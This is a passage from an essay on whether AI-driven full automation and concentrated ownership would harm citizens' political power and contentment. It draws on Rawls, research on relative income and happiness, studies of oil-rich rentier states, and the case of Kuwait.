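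Claassen (2021), in *Property and Political Power*, notes that many twentieth-century philosophers defended combining free markets with widely shared property. O'Neill, in *Justice, Power and Participatory Socialism*, places Piketty's proposals in the tradition of Meade and Anthony Atkinson, because they would disperse economic power as well as income.

Rawls's preference is relevant because generous payments from the owners of AI would be an extreme form of welfare-state capitalism. Everyone might have a high minimum income, but a few people would own nearly all productive assets. Rawls did allow inequalities that benefit the worst-off, and concentrated ownership might make the poorest people richer than any other system would, but he ranked equal basic liberties, including political ones, above gains in income. He applied this ranking only to societies with reasonably favourable conditions,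 since a starving country may have more urgent needs. That exception would not apply under abundance, so by his reasoning greater wealth would make concentrated power harder to justify.

A parent whose child had a fatal disease might reject the ranking of control above income and gladly accept a kindly autocrat who offered a cure. But this objection works only if the autocrat is the only source of the cure, and Rawls's supporters would ask why a rich society could not provide it without giving up control.

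Spreading ownership thinly would not achieve what Rawls wanted, because if the poorer half of the population held about 0.5% of the shares, they would lose every vote on what the machines should build. Skills, the productive asset most people own today, would also lose their market value under full automation, so people would need to own machines, land and company shares instead.

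## What relative-income studies show

Pettit would object to people living on an owner's payments even if all of them were happy. The contentment test is whether they would be happy, and researchers know far more about it than about the other two tests. They have asked millions of people how satisfied they are with their lives, and a few have studied people whose neighbours or colleagues had just got ahead. For AI, the relevant question is how the poorer half of the toy economy would feel if its income rose from 15 to 50 while the richer half's rose from 85 to 9,950.

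### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer people reported more happiness than poorer people in the same country, yet a country's average happiness showed no lasting rise as the country grew richer. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the modern version, that at any one time richer people and richer countries are happier on average, but over the long run countries that grow faster do not become happier any faster.

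Social comparison could explain both halves of the paradox. If people judge their income by other people's, they become happier when only their own income rises, but not when everyone's does. People also adapt to higher incomes and come to see former luxuries as necessities. O'Connor adds that growth can bring pollution, congestion and weaker social ties, which may cancel some of its benefits. If comparison is the main cause, Musk's castles would leave people about as content as they are now.

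Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, rejected the Easterlin paradox. Using several decades of surveys from more countries, they found that happiness tended to rise as a country's economy grew, with no income level beyond which richer countries stopped being happier. They concluded that absolute income clearly matters and that comparison with others matters less.

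Part of the dispute is about how long a period the surveys cover. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers with the economy, so surveys over a short period can make it look as if growth brings lasting happiness. In *Paradox Lost?* (2016), Easterlin replied that his critics had mixed such recoveries with long-run trends. He and O'Connor also treat 13 formerly communist countries separately, because surveys there began after the collapse and recorded only the recovery. This choice is reasonable, but it makes the paradox look stronger, and a sceptic could fairly ask why recoveries of that length should not count.

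Growth has not clearly made people happier even in poor countries, where the effect should be easiest to find. Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, but average life satisfaction fell. In India, life satisfaction stagnated during rapid growth. Across 71 less developed countries, Easterlin and O'Connor found a weaker link between growth and happiness than in rich countries, and neither link was statistically significant.

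Even the largest estimate implies that raising a country's growth rate by one percentage point would take about a hundred years to lift average happiness by one point. By then, the economy would be about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. If each further 2.7-fold increase added another point of happiness, hundredfold growth would add about 4.6 points, taking Americans from an average of about 7 past the top of the 10-point scale. That result makes the extrapolation unreliable, but it does show that a weak effect of ordinary growth tells us little about the effect of growth as large as Musk predicts.

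How a country divides its growth may matter more. O'Connor cites work by Mikucka and colleagues, who found that happiness is more likely to rise with growth when income inequality is stable or falling and social ties do not weaken. Oishi and Kesebir found that growth did not improve happiness when inequality rose. These findings are correlations, but they concern the combination of fast growth and widening inequality that Trammell and Patel predict for AI. Easterlin credited lasting gains in happiness to full employment and the social safety net. Full automation could end full employment and leave everyone relying on the safety net.

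### Do people grade their lives more harshly than they used to?

The argument so far depends on a 7 in 1959 meaning the same as a 7 in 2008. On the Cantril ladder, a widely used survey question, people place themselves between 0, the worst possible life for them, and 10, the best possible. The best possible life in 1959 did not include modern cancer treatment or the internet. If people's idea of a 10 improves along with their lives, their answers can stay the same while they become more satisfied.

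*Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) compares how people rated their lives at the time with how they later remembered them. Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average in 1959 and 6.81 in 1964, a gain of 0.23. But when asked in 1964 to rate their lives five years earlier, they answered 5.92 on average, so they felt that they had gained 0.89.

People may remember the past as worse than it was. To measure this, Prati and Senik surveyed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, and found that people underrated their own recent satisfaction by 0.12 points. After correcting for that error, satisfaction still rose by 0.77 points between 1959 and 1964, more than three times the rise in reported scores. Chaining such corrections together up to 2008, they estimated that satisfaction had roughly doubled or grown two and a half times, depending on how they assumed the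 scale had changed. Under one assumption, the average American in 2008 would score 17.2 on the ten-point scale of 1959. Income per person almost tripled over the same period, so on this reading satisfaction rose along with income and there is no paradox.

The memory correction is the weak point, because Prati and Senik measure the error over two weeks and assume it is the same over five years. People who believe in progress may well exaggerate how bad things used to be. Prati and Senik still found a rise when they tried an error five times as large. But they concede that nobody can yet tell whether people have become more satisfied and grade their lives more harshly, or have adapted and become harder to satisfy, in which case the flat line is correct.

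Some evidence from hard times suggests that people do change how they grade their lives. Ukrainians reported about the same life satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, though the war very likely made their lives worse. Prati and Senik's index, which corrects for changes in grading, shows a significant fall.

A second problem with the scale is that its steps may be unequal. If everyone starts at 6, and then half drop to 4 while the other half rise to 9, the average rises to 6.5. But if each step below 6 matters twice as much as each step above it, the losers have lost more than the winners have gained, and the true average has fallen. This kind of error could occur in any society where some people gain and others lose.

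Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested how much uneven steps on well-being scales distort results. In experiments, most people used the steps as if they were nearly equal. The researchers then recalculated 28,000 published results on well-being and found that plausible unevenness could reverse the direction of about 25% of them. Precise results and those from natural experiments were much less likely to reverse. Comparisons of the size of effects, such as how much extra income would make up for losing a job, were sensitive to unevenness. A finding that rich neighbours make people less happy is therefore easier to trust than an estimate of how much less happy.

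### When a neighbour or a colleague gets ahead

National averages cannot isolate the effect of comparing incomes, because too much else changes when a country grows. Some economists have instead looked for cases where little changed except other people's incomes or what people knew about those incomes.

Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) followed roughly 10,000 Americans through two rounds of a national survey and matched them to average earnings in their local area. To avoid mistaking the effects of a local boom for envy, Luttmer estimated each area's earnings from its mix of jobs and the national pay for those jobs. People whose neighbours earned more were less happy than others with the same income. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as an equal fall in the person's own income. The effect was stronger for people who socialised more with their neighbours,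 which fits an explanation based on comparison better than one based on high local prices. But people choose where to live, and following the same people over time removes only part of that problem. Kaiser and Lepinteur also found that claims of this kind, that the two effects are equal in size, are fragile.

*Inequality at Work* (2012), by David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez, reports a cleaner test. After a newspaper put the salaries of California's public employees online, the researchers told a random selection of University of California staff about the website and surveyed everyone a few days later. Staff paid less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied with their pay and work, and more of them planned to look for another job. Staff above the median were no more satisfied. Nobody's pay had changed, so the information alone caused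 the drop in satisfaction. But only about a fifth of those contacted replied, and the survey measured feelings about work, which may have little effect on satisfaction with life as a whole.

A similar test took place across Norway in 2001, when tax records that had long been public in principle went online and anyone could look up a neighbour from home. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, Ricardo Perez-Truglia showed in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (2020) that after the records went online, the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians widened by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. The gaps widened more among people with better internet access, and no similar change occurred in Germany.

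Evidence from lotteries is more mixed. Each week the Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postcode and gives ticket holders there €12,500 per ticket and a new BMW. *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (Kuhn, Kooreman, Soetevent and Kapteyn, 2011) found that non-playing households next door to winners spent more on cars than other non-players did, but were no less happy six months later. The winners were no happier either, so the prize may have been too small, or the survey too late, to show much effect.

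In western Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave randomly chosen poor households either about $400 or about $1,500, adjusted for local prices. Johannes Haushofer, James Reisinger and Jeremy Shapiro reported in *Your Gain Is My Pain* (2015) that life satisfaction fell when neighbours grew richer, and fell most among people who had received nothing. A rise in neighbours' wealth lowered satisfaction more than an equal rise in one's own wealth increased it, though the drop faded with time. So a person could grow richer and still end up less satisfied because the neighbours had received more.

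Local spending by recipients can soften this. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), by Dennis Egger and colleagues, studied a later and larger Kenyan experiment that paid about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households across 653 villages. Families who received nothing also spent more, because recipients spent their money at local shops and on local labour. The richer half of the toy economy would have little reason to spend its money that way if machines made everything it wanted. A payment to every citizen would at least avoid the situation in the first experiment, where one family got money and the family next door did not.

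### The meta-analysis of 168 studies

If comparison makes people unhappy, unequal places should be less happy than equal ones. Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett argued in *The Spirit Level* (2009) that they are, and that inequality makes whole societies ill. The social psychologist Nicolas Sommet was "totally convinced" when he read the book in 2014, until he saw how poorly the data fitted it, according to the LIVES Centre's *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026). An early test, Sommet and Elliot's *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness* (2022), found effects equivalent to zero.

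Sommet and four colleagues then published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, in *Nature* in November 2025. It covers 168 studies, 11.4 million people and 38,335 places, from neighbourhoods to countries. The three previous meta-analyses each covered 9 to 24 studies. Because journals prefer striking results, the team also asked researchers in the field for unpublished findings.

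People in more unequal places did not report significantly lower well-being, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health*. A rise of 0.05 in the Gini coefficient was associated with about 2% lower odds of reporting higher well-being (odds ratio 0.979), with a plausible range from 5% lower to 1% higher. Mental health initially looked worse in unequal places, but that result came from small studies with large effects and disappeared when the researchers corrected for them. About 95% of 768 alternative analyses gave consistent results.

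The average hides differences by income and inflation. Inequality was associated with worse mental health only in low-income samples. People in more unequal places reported lower well-being where inflation was high and slightly higher well-being where it was low. Sommet's team found these patterns partly by searching through more than 500 national indicators, which often turns up coincidences, but the patterns appeared again in Gallup polls of up to two million people. In a summary that Conversable Economist's *economic inequality does not cause lower subjective ratings of well being* (2026) quotes, the team calls inequality a catalyst that amplifies poverty and inflation, not a root cause of distress.

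This is the optimists' best evidence on contentment. If inequality damages mental health only where people are poor, a society that had ended poverty could be highly unequal without that damage. Sommet recommends putting poverty reduction ahead of narrowing income gaps.

The underlying studies are weak, however. The team rated 80% of them at high risk of bias using ROBINS-E, a standard checklist for studies without random assignment. Pooling biased studies makes an estimate more precise without making it more accurate. The team also used GRADE, a system for rating how far to trust a body of evidence, and rated the null results as more certain than those showing harm. That favours Sommet's conclusion, but only relative to the evidence against it.

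Rakesh, Shiba and colleagues (2025), including Pickett, had argued the opposite a few months earlier in *Economic Inequality and Mental Health*. They cite a review of 42 papers in which about 55% linked inequality with worse mental health and 12% with better. Such counts are vulnerable to the publication bias that Sommet's team corrected for. Rakesh and colleagues' better argument is that even a small effect can harm many people. In a country of 10 million where 10% of people have depression, a 1% relative increase in risk would mean 10,000 more cases. The Sommet team's estimates rule out large effects, but not one that small.

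*Mind the gap* (2025) reports that, in data from 71 countries, people's well-being is more closely linked to how unequal they think their society is than to how unequal it really is. This may be because people compare themselves with others, or because unhappy people judge their society more harshly.

### Why both findings can be true

People compare themselves with those they can see, whereas a Gini coefficient measures inequality across a whole place. The Finns in Xu and colleagues' experiment cared more about their rank among similar people than about their rank in the country. A country could become far more unequal because a few hundred rich owners became much richer, without any change in what anybody's colleagues earn.

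In the first Kenyan experiment, Haushofer, Reisinger and Shapiro found that people's life satisfaction fell when their neighbours became richer, but that changes in a village's overall inequality had no separate effect.

Averages can also hide the effects of comparison. If looking up tax records makes richer Norwegians happier and poorer ones unhappier by the same amount, the country's average happiness does not change.

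If Luttmer's result carried over to the toy economy, contentment would depend on who lives near whom. A family that went from 15 to 50 would feel about as satisfied as before if its neighbours did the same. It would feel much worse if it lived among the richer half, despite having more than three times as much to spend.

Card and his colleagues found that an employee's rank mattered more than the size of the pay gap. If only rank matters, extreme concentration of AI wealth would add nothing to the discontent that ordinary inequality already causes, because someone at the 30th percentile stays there whether the people at the top have six times as much or two hundred times as much. Rakesh and colleagues argue that income rank predicts distress and suicidal thoughts better than income does, but this supports their case less than they suppose, because widening the gaps does not change anyone's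 rank. Studies suggesting that relative income matters more to people's satisfaction in unequal places support their case better.

Comparison can also change how people live without changing the happiness they report. The Dutch non-players, for example, bought more cars but reported no less happiness. According to AMCIS's *A Revised Framework on the Psychology of Economic Inequality* (2026), which summarises a lecture by Sommet, inequality predicts longer working hours, spending for show and financial risk-taking more reliably than it predicts unhappiness. The longer hours are consistent with Hirsch's argument.

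### Gaps outside the range of the data

National Gini coefficients for income are about 0.28 in Sweden and 0.53 in Brazil, according to pmarquez, in *From Unmet Basic Needs to Mental Distress*, far below Trammell and Patel's 0.95 for full automation. If the effect that Sommet's team estimated simply accumulated with each further 0.05, the result would look like this:

| Rise in the Gini coefficient | Change in the odds of reporting higher well-being | Plausible range |
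|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| From the US figure of 0.42 to the record 0.63 | −9% | −19% to +3% |
| From 0.42 to 0.95 | −20% | −41% to +9% |

An effect too small to notice between two ordinary countries could therefore be large after full automation, or it could still be zero. The relationship might also become stronger or weaker at such extreme inequality, and nobody has surveyed a rich country where almost all income goes to a few owners. The experiments do not help much because they involved much smaller gaps. The employees Card studied were comparing salaries within one university, and GiveDirectly's larger payment was less than four times its smaller one.

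People who say they are satisfied are also not necessarily safe. A Saudi citizen can be satisfied with a comfortable income and have no way to vote out the king. Reported satisfaction barely changed in the Ukrainian surveys during the invasion, so it might not change if people slowly lost control of their government.

Governments or owners could raise contentment by making themselves harder to watch. Norway ended anonymous searches of its tax records in 2014. Perez-Truglia's evidence suggests this should have spared poorer Norwegians some unhappiness, but the change also made it harder for journalists or neighbours to check a rich person's taxes without that person knowing. An owner of AI who kept his fortune out of the news might likewise make other people a little happier while leaving them less informed about what he was doing with it.

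## What research on oil-rich states shows

Surveys can show whether people are content with a payment, but not whether it will continue. The closest evidence on that comes from countries whose governments already rely on oil revenue rather than their people's earnings. Some of these governments have built schools and hospitals for everyone, while others have kept nearly all the money within a small group.

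### What makes a state a rentier state

The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, using it for a state that receives large rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi, who edited *The Rentier State* (1987) with Giacomo Luciani, added that the rents must go straight to the government and that "only a few are engaged in the generation of this rent", while everyone else helps to distribute or spend it. Luciani contrasted such "allocation states", which hand money out, with "production states", which have to raise it from their own people.

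Writers often sum up the theory by reversing the slogan of the American Revolution to "no representation without taxation." Historians have argued that people in early modern England and France demanded a say in government because kings were trying to tax them. A king with oil revenue would not have needed to ask them for money.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, described three ways oil might keep a government authoritarian, which he called the rentier, repression and modernisation effects.

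The rentier effect describes how a government can use easy money to avoid public pressure. It can keep taxes low, so that fewer people ask how they are spent, hand out jobs and favours, and stop independent groups from forming. According to the political scientist Kiren Chaudhry, whom Ross quotes, Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civic organisations and set up others that suited them.

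Under the repression effect, people in an oil-rich state may want democracy as much as people elsewhere do, but their government can afford to stop them from getting it. In the 1990s, for example, the Republic of Congo used an oil boom to build up its army and train a special presidential guard.

The modernisation effect concerns society more than the state. In most countries that grow rich, people stay in school longer and move into specialised jobs. Education makes it easier for them to organise, and workers with rare skills are hard to replace, so they can bargain with those in power. A country can grow rich from oil without its people getting more schooling or moving into specialised jobs.

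All three could operate at once, and Ross found at least limited support for each. The intelligence curse is mainly a version of the rentier effect, to which the political scientist John Waterbury raised an early objection. He saw little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for their spending. Heavy taxes had provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but the revolts had not turned into pressure for democracy.

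### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Ross tested the link between oil and democracy in 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic). He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's democracy score five years earlier. For each percentage point of national output that a country earned by exporting oil, gas or coal, its score was about 0.035 lower five years later. Kuwait's fuel exports came to 46% of its output, which implies a score 1.6 points lower than if it had exported none. In the same model, doubling a country's income raised its score by about 0.6, so fuel exports worth 18% of output would cancel that gain.

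A weakness of the result, which Ross reported in a footnote, is that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with its own past. This comparison accounts for anything permanent about a country, such as a long tradition of monarchy, that might have kept it authoritarian with or without oil.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built on this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data from 1800 to 2006, they compared countries with their own past and found no sign that oil or minerals made them less democratic. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries one at a time. As resource income grew, democracy seemed to suffer in eight countries and improve in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

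Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the years before the 1970s and wrong about the years since. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil until Mexico did in 1918. For the next half-century, most of the rents from oil outside the West went to a handful of international companies known as the Seven Sisters. In the 1970s governments nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies to accept new terms. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Haber and Menaldo therefore mixed about 30 years in which governments held the oil money with 175 years in which they mostly did not.

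Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold to $500 per person, countries below it were five times as likely to become democratic as those above it.

Andersen and Ross also objected to the country-by-country examination. Haber and Menaldo saw that many oil states had become more democratic over time and concluded that oil had done them no harm. But most of the world became more democratic after the mid-1970s, and oil states did so more slowly, so their gains don't show that oil was harmless.

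That is a strong reply, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If Andersen and Ross assume that oil began to matter in 1980, they estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If they assume 1984, the estimate is 4.7 points. They expect both figures to understate the damage, because the model averages over democracies, which oil may not harm. They also admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. Oil prices soared in the same decade, so governments would have had much more oil money even without nationalisation.

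Most researchers agree with Ross that oil tends to harm democracy. Ross (2013) reports in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* that a pooled analysis of 29 studies found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy. The evidence is strongest that oil helps existing dictatorships survive. No country with a high oil and gas income has made a lasting move to democracy since 1960. Researchers disagree about whether oil also weakens existing democracies, partly because there are few oil-rich democracies to study.

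### Is the pattern only about the Gulf?

Most of the countries with the highest oil incomes and no record of democracy are in the Middle East and North Africa. Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the resource curse, if there is one, is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic. Most African producers made some progress toward democracy and then stalled, and producers in Southeast Asia split between democracies and lasting dictatorships.

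Smith and Waldner think the small Gulf principalities distort the statistics through survivorship bias. If oil helped some tiny sheikhdoms become independent countries while similar ones without oil were absorbed by their neighbours, a list of today's countries would include the oil-rich monarchies but not the poor ones we should compare them with. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner find no evidence of a political curse, and they suggest that oil has helped some new democracies become stable.

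This seriously challenges any general law about oil, but it is less reassuring about AI. In Mexico and Indonesia, which both became democratic, oil was one industry among several. A country that got almost all its income from machines would look more like the Gulf principalities, which Smith and Waldner set aside as unusual.

According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it. His explanation, as Ross summarises it, is that rich people in very unequal countries resist democracy because they fear that poorer voters will take their wealth. If a government can pay for schools with oil money, the rich have less to fear. This reassurance would not apply to privately owned AI, because voters would want to share wealth that belonged to the rich. It might apply if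 the government owned the AI.

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, used synthetic control to study 12 countries that found oil. They compared each country with a weighted average of countries that had no oil shock but had looked similar beforehand. In most cases, the country that found oil ended up less democratic in the long run than its comparison group. Countries that were already very democratic when they found oil did not suffer this harm.

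Brock Smith's *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013) examines major resource discoveries since 1950 in countries that had not previously been rich in resources. Average income rose and stayed higher, people received more education, and fewer infants died, but democratic institutions grew weaker. Critics of concentrated AI wealth describe a similar future, in which most people live better but have less say. The findings also support Frankfurt's side, since they suggest that many parents would gladly have accepted less say in return for these gains.

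Masi and Ricciuti's finding is the more hopeful one for established democracies that might grow rich from AI. But 12 countries is a small sample, and all of them still needed their people's work. Where parliaments survived an oil discovery, voters still paid taxes, staffed the ministries and could go on strike.

### Do people watch tax money more closely?

The rentier effect depends on people caring more about how a government spends their taxes than about how it spends money from elsewhere. For example, a new presidential palace might annoy someone who has just paid a tax bill more than someone who has never paid tax and so never felt the money was theirs.

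Laura Paler tested this in an experiment in Indonesia's Blora district, reported in *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013). She led some residents to think of the local government's money as their taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. According to Ross, the tax group did more to monitor public officials, but the windfall group did not.

Later experiments in Africa pointed the other way. *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes in Ghana and Uganda* (2019), by Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner, Daniel Nielson and Stephen Knack, found that people demanded about as much accountability for oil revenue and foreign aid as for taxes. Survey evidence from Africa is less clear-cut. Ross cites a study of 15 African countries by Eoin McGuirk, which found that people living where resource rents had grown wanted democracy less and thought the government enforced taxes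 less strictly. McGuirk's finding is a correlation, while the experiments controlled what people learned.

If the Ghanaian and Ugandan result holds elsewhere, citizens might watch AI money as closely as they watch their taxes. This would remove the psychological part of the theory, but not the leverage that taxpayers have because the government needs their money. These experiments changed only what people thought about the government's money, not what the government needed. Citizens of an AI-rich state might follow the budget closely and still have no money the government needs.

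Windfalls may also change how politicians behave. In Brazil, the federal government sends money to towns and audits some of them at random. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues found that when a town's transfers rose by 10%, auditors were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to find corruption. Candidates for mayor were also less educated. Brazil was a democracy, so voters could have removed these mayors. In autocracies, Jørgen Andersen and colleagues estimated that people move at least 8% of oil and gas money into bank accounts in tax havens.

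### Why some oil rulers are generous

Rentier-state theorists expected rulers to use oil money to buy people's loyalty with free services. Other scholars, including Acemoglu and Robinson, expected the opposite, because rulers who do not need a productive population gain little from educating it, and educated people might cause trouble. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) shows that each prediction has come true in some oil-rich states.

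| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and other resource rents per person, 1995–2014 | about $8,000 a year | about $8,000 a year |
| Ruler | Sultan Qaboos, from 1970 | Teodoro Obiang, from the 1970s |
| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |

Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor in the 1970s, and one man then ruled each for decades. Oman set up a national health service and schools. In Equatorial Guinea, Obiang's small entourage monopolised the money, and the state did little except run its security forces.

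Eibl and Hertog argue that the difference comes from the threats rulers faced, and they support this with British diplomats' records from Oman. Oman discovered oil in the mid-1960s under Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, who refused to spend the money on his people. In 1968 he gave 75% of the budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it had educated the people.

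By then a rebellion had broken out in the southern region of Dhofar. Its leaders complained that Oman remained poor while its neighbours grew rich. In 1968 the movement became openly Marxist and set out to free the whole country. In 1969 a separate, more urban group began organising discontented young Omanis. When that group attacked soldiers in the north in 1970, Qaboos and his British backers deposed Said.

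Qaboos believed that development would prevent a revolution. Within days of the coup he ordered schools, health facilities and water supplies. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 to 68 by 1973. He did not cut military spending to pay for this. In 1975 defence and security still took 45% of a much larger budget. By 1976 he had defeated the rebels, partly by welcoming back those who changed sides.

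One country could be a special case, especially one where Britain had so much influence, so Eibl and Hertog looked at the rest of the world from 1950 onwards. They counted a country as threatened when an organised mass movement posed a substantial danger to the regime. They separated movements that wanted to take over the central government from those that wanted to break away, and oil-rich states from others. They compared the threatened countries with artificial twins, much as Masi and Ricciuti did, and followed them for 15 years.

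The clearest results are for secondary schooling, which is expensive and which foreign donors have funded unevenly. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of children enrolled, compared with what Eibl and Hertog would have expected without the threat.

| Type of movement | Oil-rich states | Oil-poor states |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to take over the central government | +15.0 | −0.5 |
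| Wanted to break away | +0.4 | −5.5 |

Only the +15.0 and the −5.5 are large enough to rule out chance. In oil-rich states facing a movement to take over the government, access to basic schooling and health care also became more equal, because rulers had both a reason to win people over and the money to do it. Rulers of oil-poor states had the same reason but had to choose between paying for soldiers and paying for schools. Separatists usually want self-rule, so better hospitals were unlikely to satisfy them.

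The schooling figure for the key group rests on only nine countries. The pattern appears clearly only for left-wing movements, perhaps because only they demand a share of the wealth. Movements do not arise at random, so something else about these countries might explain both the rebellion and the schools, although Eibl and Hertog checked that the countries had followed the same path as their twins beforehand. They did not test whether unthreatened oil rulers do less for their people than rulers without oil. They do show that oil money alone did not reliably produce welfare, and that it produced welfare much more often when rulers were afraid.

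This fits the theory that rulers share wealth when refusing would be dangerous. But Sultan Said faced the same rebels as his son and decided against sharing, because he thought schools would create more rebels. So fear was not enough, and the ruler also had to believe that sharing would make him safer.

Eibl and Hertog's results are also partly encouraging for people who would depend on AI payments. Left-wing movements had virtually disappeared from Oman by the late 1970s, yet its government has kept providing generous services. Once a government runs hospitals, closing them gives people something to unite against, but this protects them only if a united population can still frighten the ruler. Eibl and Hertog also found that governments in every type of country became more repressive after a threat, so even the generous ones did not rely on generosity alone.

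### How far AI resembles oil

Under full automation, a few people would produce nearly all the income and everyone else would live on it, which is close to Beblawi's definition of a rentier state. Mahdavy's and Beblawi's other conditions, that foreigners pay the rents and that the money goes to the government, fit less well.

At present AI income goes mainly to private companies, which then pay some tax. This may weaken the worry about governments, since in Andersen and Ross's history oil did little to entrench rulers while companies kept most of the rents. Similarly, Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal found that in five oil-rich countries of the former Soviet Union, governments tended to build stronger tax systems where private firms dominated the oil industry. But private ownership leaves the money and the decisions with the companies' owners. It also may not last, because governments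 seized their oil industries once the sums became large enough. A government that nationalised AI to share its benefits would be in the position that oil rulers reached in the 1970s.

Oil states also sell most of their product abroad, so their rulers earn the same whether or not local people can afford anything. AI companies would have to keep customers in their own countries prosperous while workers still earn wages and buy things, which should ease the worry during the transition. Under full automation, they would no longer need to. If an owner paid citizens 50 and they spent it all on the owner's goods, the owner would get the money back but would have given away the goods, so the owner would have been richer keeping them.

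Countries without AI companies of their own are comparable to states without oil. Their people could lose wages to foreign machines while the profits went abroad, where their governments could not tax them. In Eibl and Hertog's data, threatened rulers without oil did not expand welfare, because they had no spare money. Even if a revolt succeeded in a country without AI companies, the new government might be unable to pay anyone.

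Drago and Laine contrast AI with oil, which eventually runs out, but a shortage of money can matter before then. When Jordan lost foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad in the 1980s, its people pressed harder for political representation, according to a study that Ross cites. A government that runs short of money needs something from its people, and they can ask for something in return. If income from AI grew steadily, the government might never run short. That would make AI more dangerous than oil, though a stock-market crash or a chip shortage could still leave a government short of money.

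The need for guards and clerks is probably the most important difference. The shah of Iran spent much of his oil income on his armed forces, but in February 1979, with crowds in the streets, the generals declared the army neutral and the monarchy fell. The sociologist Theda Skocpol traced his weakness to the lack of an independent social class with a stake in his rule. Similarly, Qaboos needed soldiers who would fight and rebels who would come home. A ruler with an automated army and administration could do without all these people, and would have less reason than Qaboos to build schools. The oil record would be a much better guide to a state that automated its factories but kept human soldiers and officials.

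The modernisation effect gives some grounds for hope, because AI would make its largest profits in countries where people have long gone to school, formed unions and run for office, whereas most Omanis could not read in 1970. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China. The finding that established democracies withstood oil discoveries is some comfort for Americans, but oil has also been found to prolong dictatorships such as China's. In both countries, though, automation would remove the bargaining power that modernisation gives people. An engineer whose skills nobody needed to pay for could still organise a campaign or stand for election where the law allowed it, but nobody in power would lose anything if she stopped work.

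## Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Norway and Alaska compared

Oil has made citizens richer in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Norway and Alaska, and in each place someone has to decide how much to pay out and to whom. Kuwait's emir and the Saudi king make these decisions without facing election, while Norwegians and Alaskans vote for the people who make them. Four cases are weaker evidence of general patterns than statistics on dozens of countries, but their histories show how governments cut benefits and what people can do about it.

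### Kuwait before and after its parliament

Before oil, Kuwait was a small port of pearl divers and merchants, and the merchants' customs duties paid for much of the ruler's government. In 1938 the leading families elected a council that tried to take charge of his finances, and he dissolved it within six months. After oil exports began in 1946, the ruler no longer needed the merchants' money. Kuwaitis still got an elected National Assembly in 1963, and it became the strongest parliament in the Gulf.

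Kuwaiti citizens receive health care and education, subsidised housing and utilities, interest-free marriage loans and monthly food rations, according to The National's *Kuwait's mass citizenship revocations explained* (2025). The most valuable benefit is usually a job. About 80% of Kuwaitis in work have a government post, which pays 40% to 60% more than a comparable private one, according to the IMF's *Kuwait* (2026). The state spends more than 31% of national output on wages and another 7% on cheap energy. In his essay *Kuwait* for the Institute of Current World Affairs, Bryn Barnard, who taught art in the country for five years, describes most of these posts as a way of moving money from the state to its citizens. He mentions one employee who drew a salary for over a decade without turning up.

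Migrants do most of the other work. Kuwait has a little over 1.5 million citizens among roughly 5 million residents. Foreigners make up 96.4% of private-sector workers and all of the 883,308 domestic workers, according to GPA's *Public-private employment divide persists* (2026). Barnard suggests that Kuwait has therefore already tried a world without work, with migrants in place of robots.

The comparison works for citizens, but it should also count migrants, who get few of the benefits. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Kuwait 2025* reports that foreign workers in private firms have needed their employer's approval to leave Kuwait since July 2025. The interior ministry can also deport foreigners on grounds as vague as "public interest", and they have no right of appeal.

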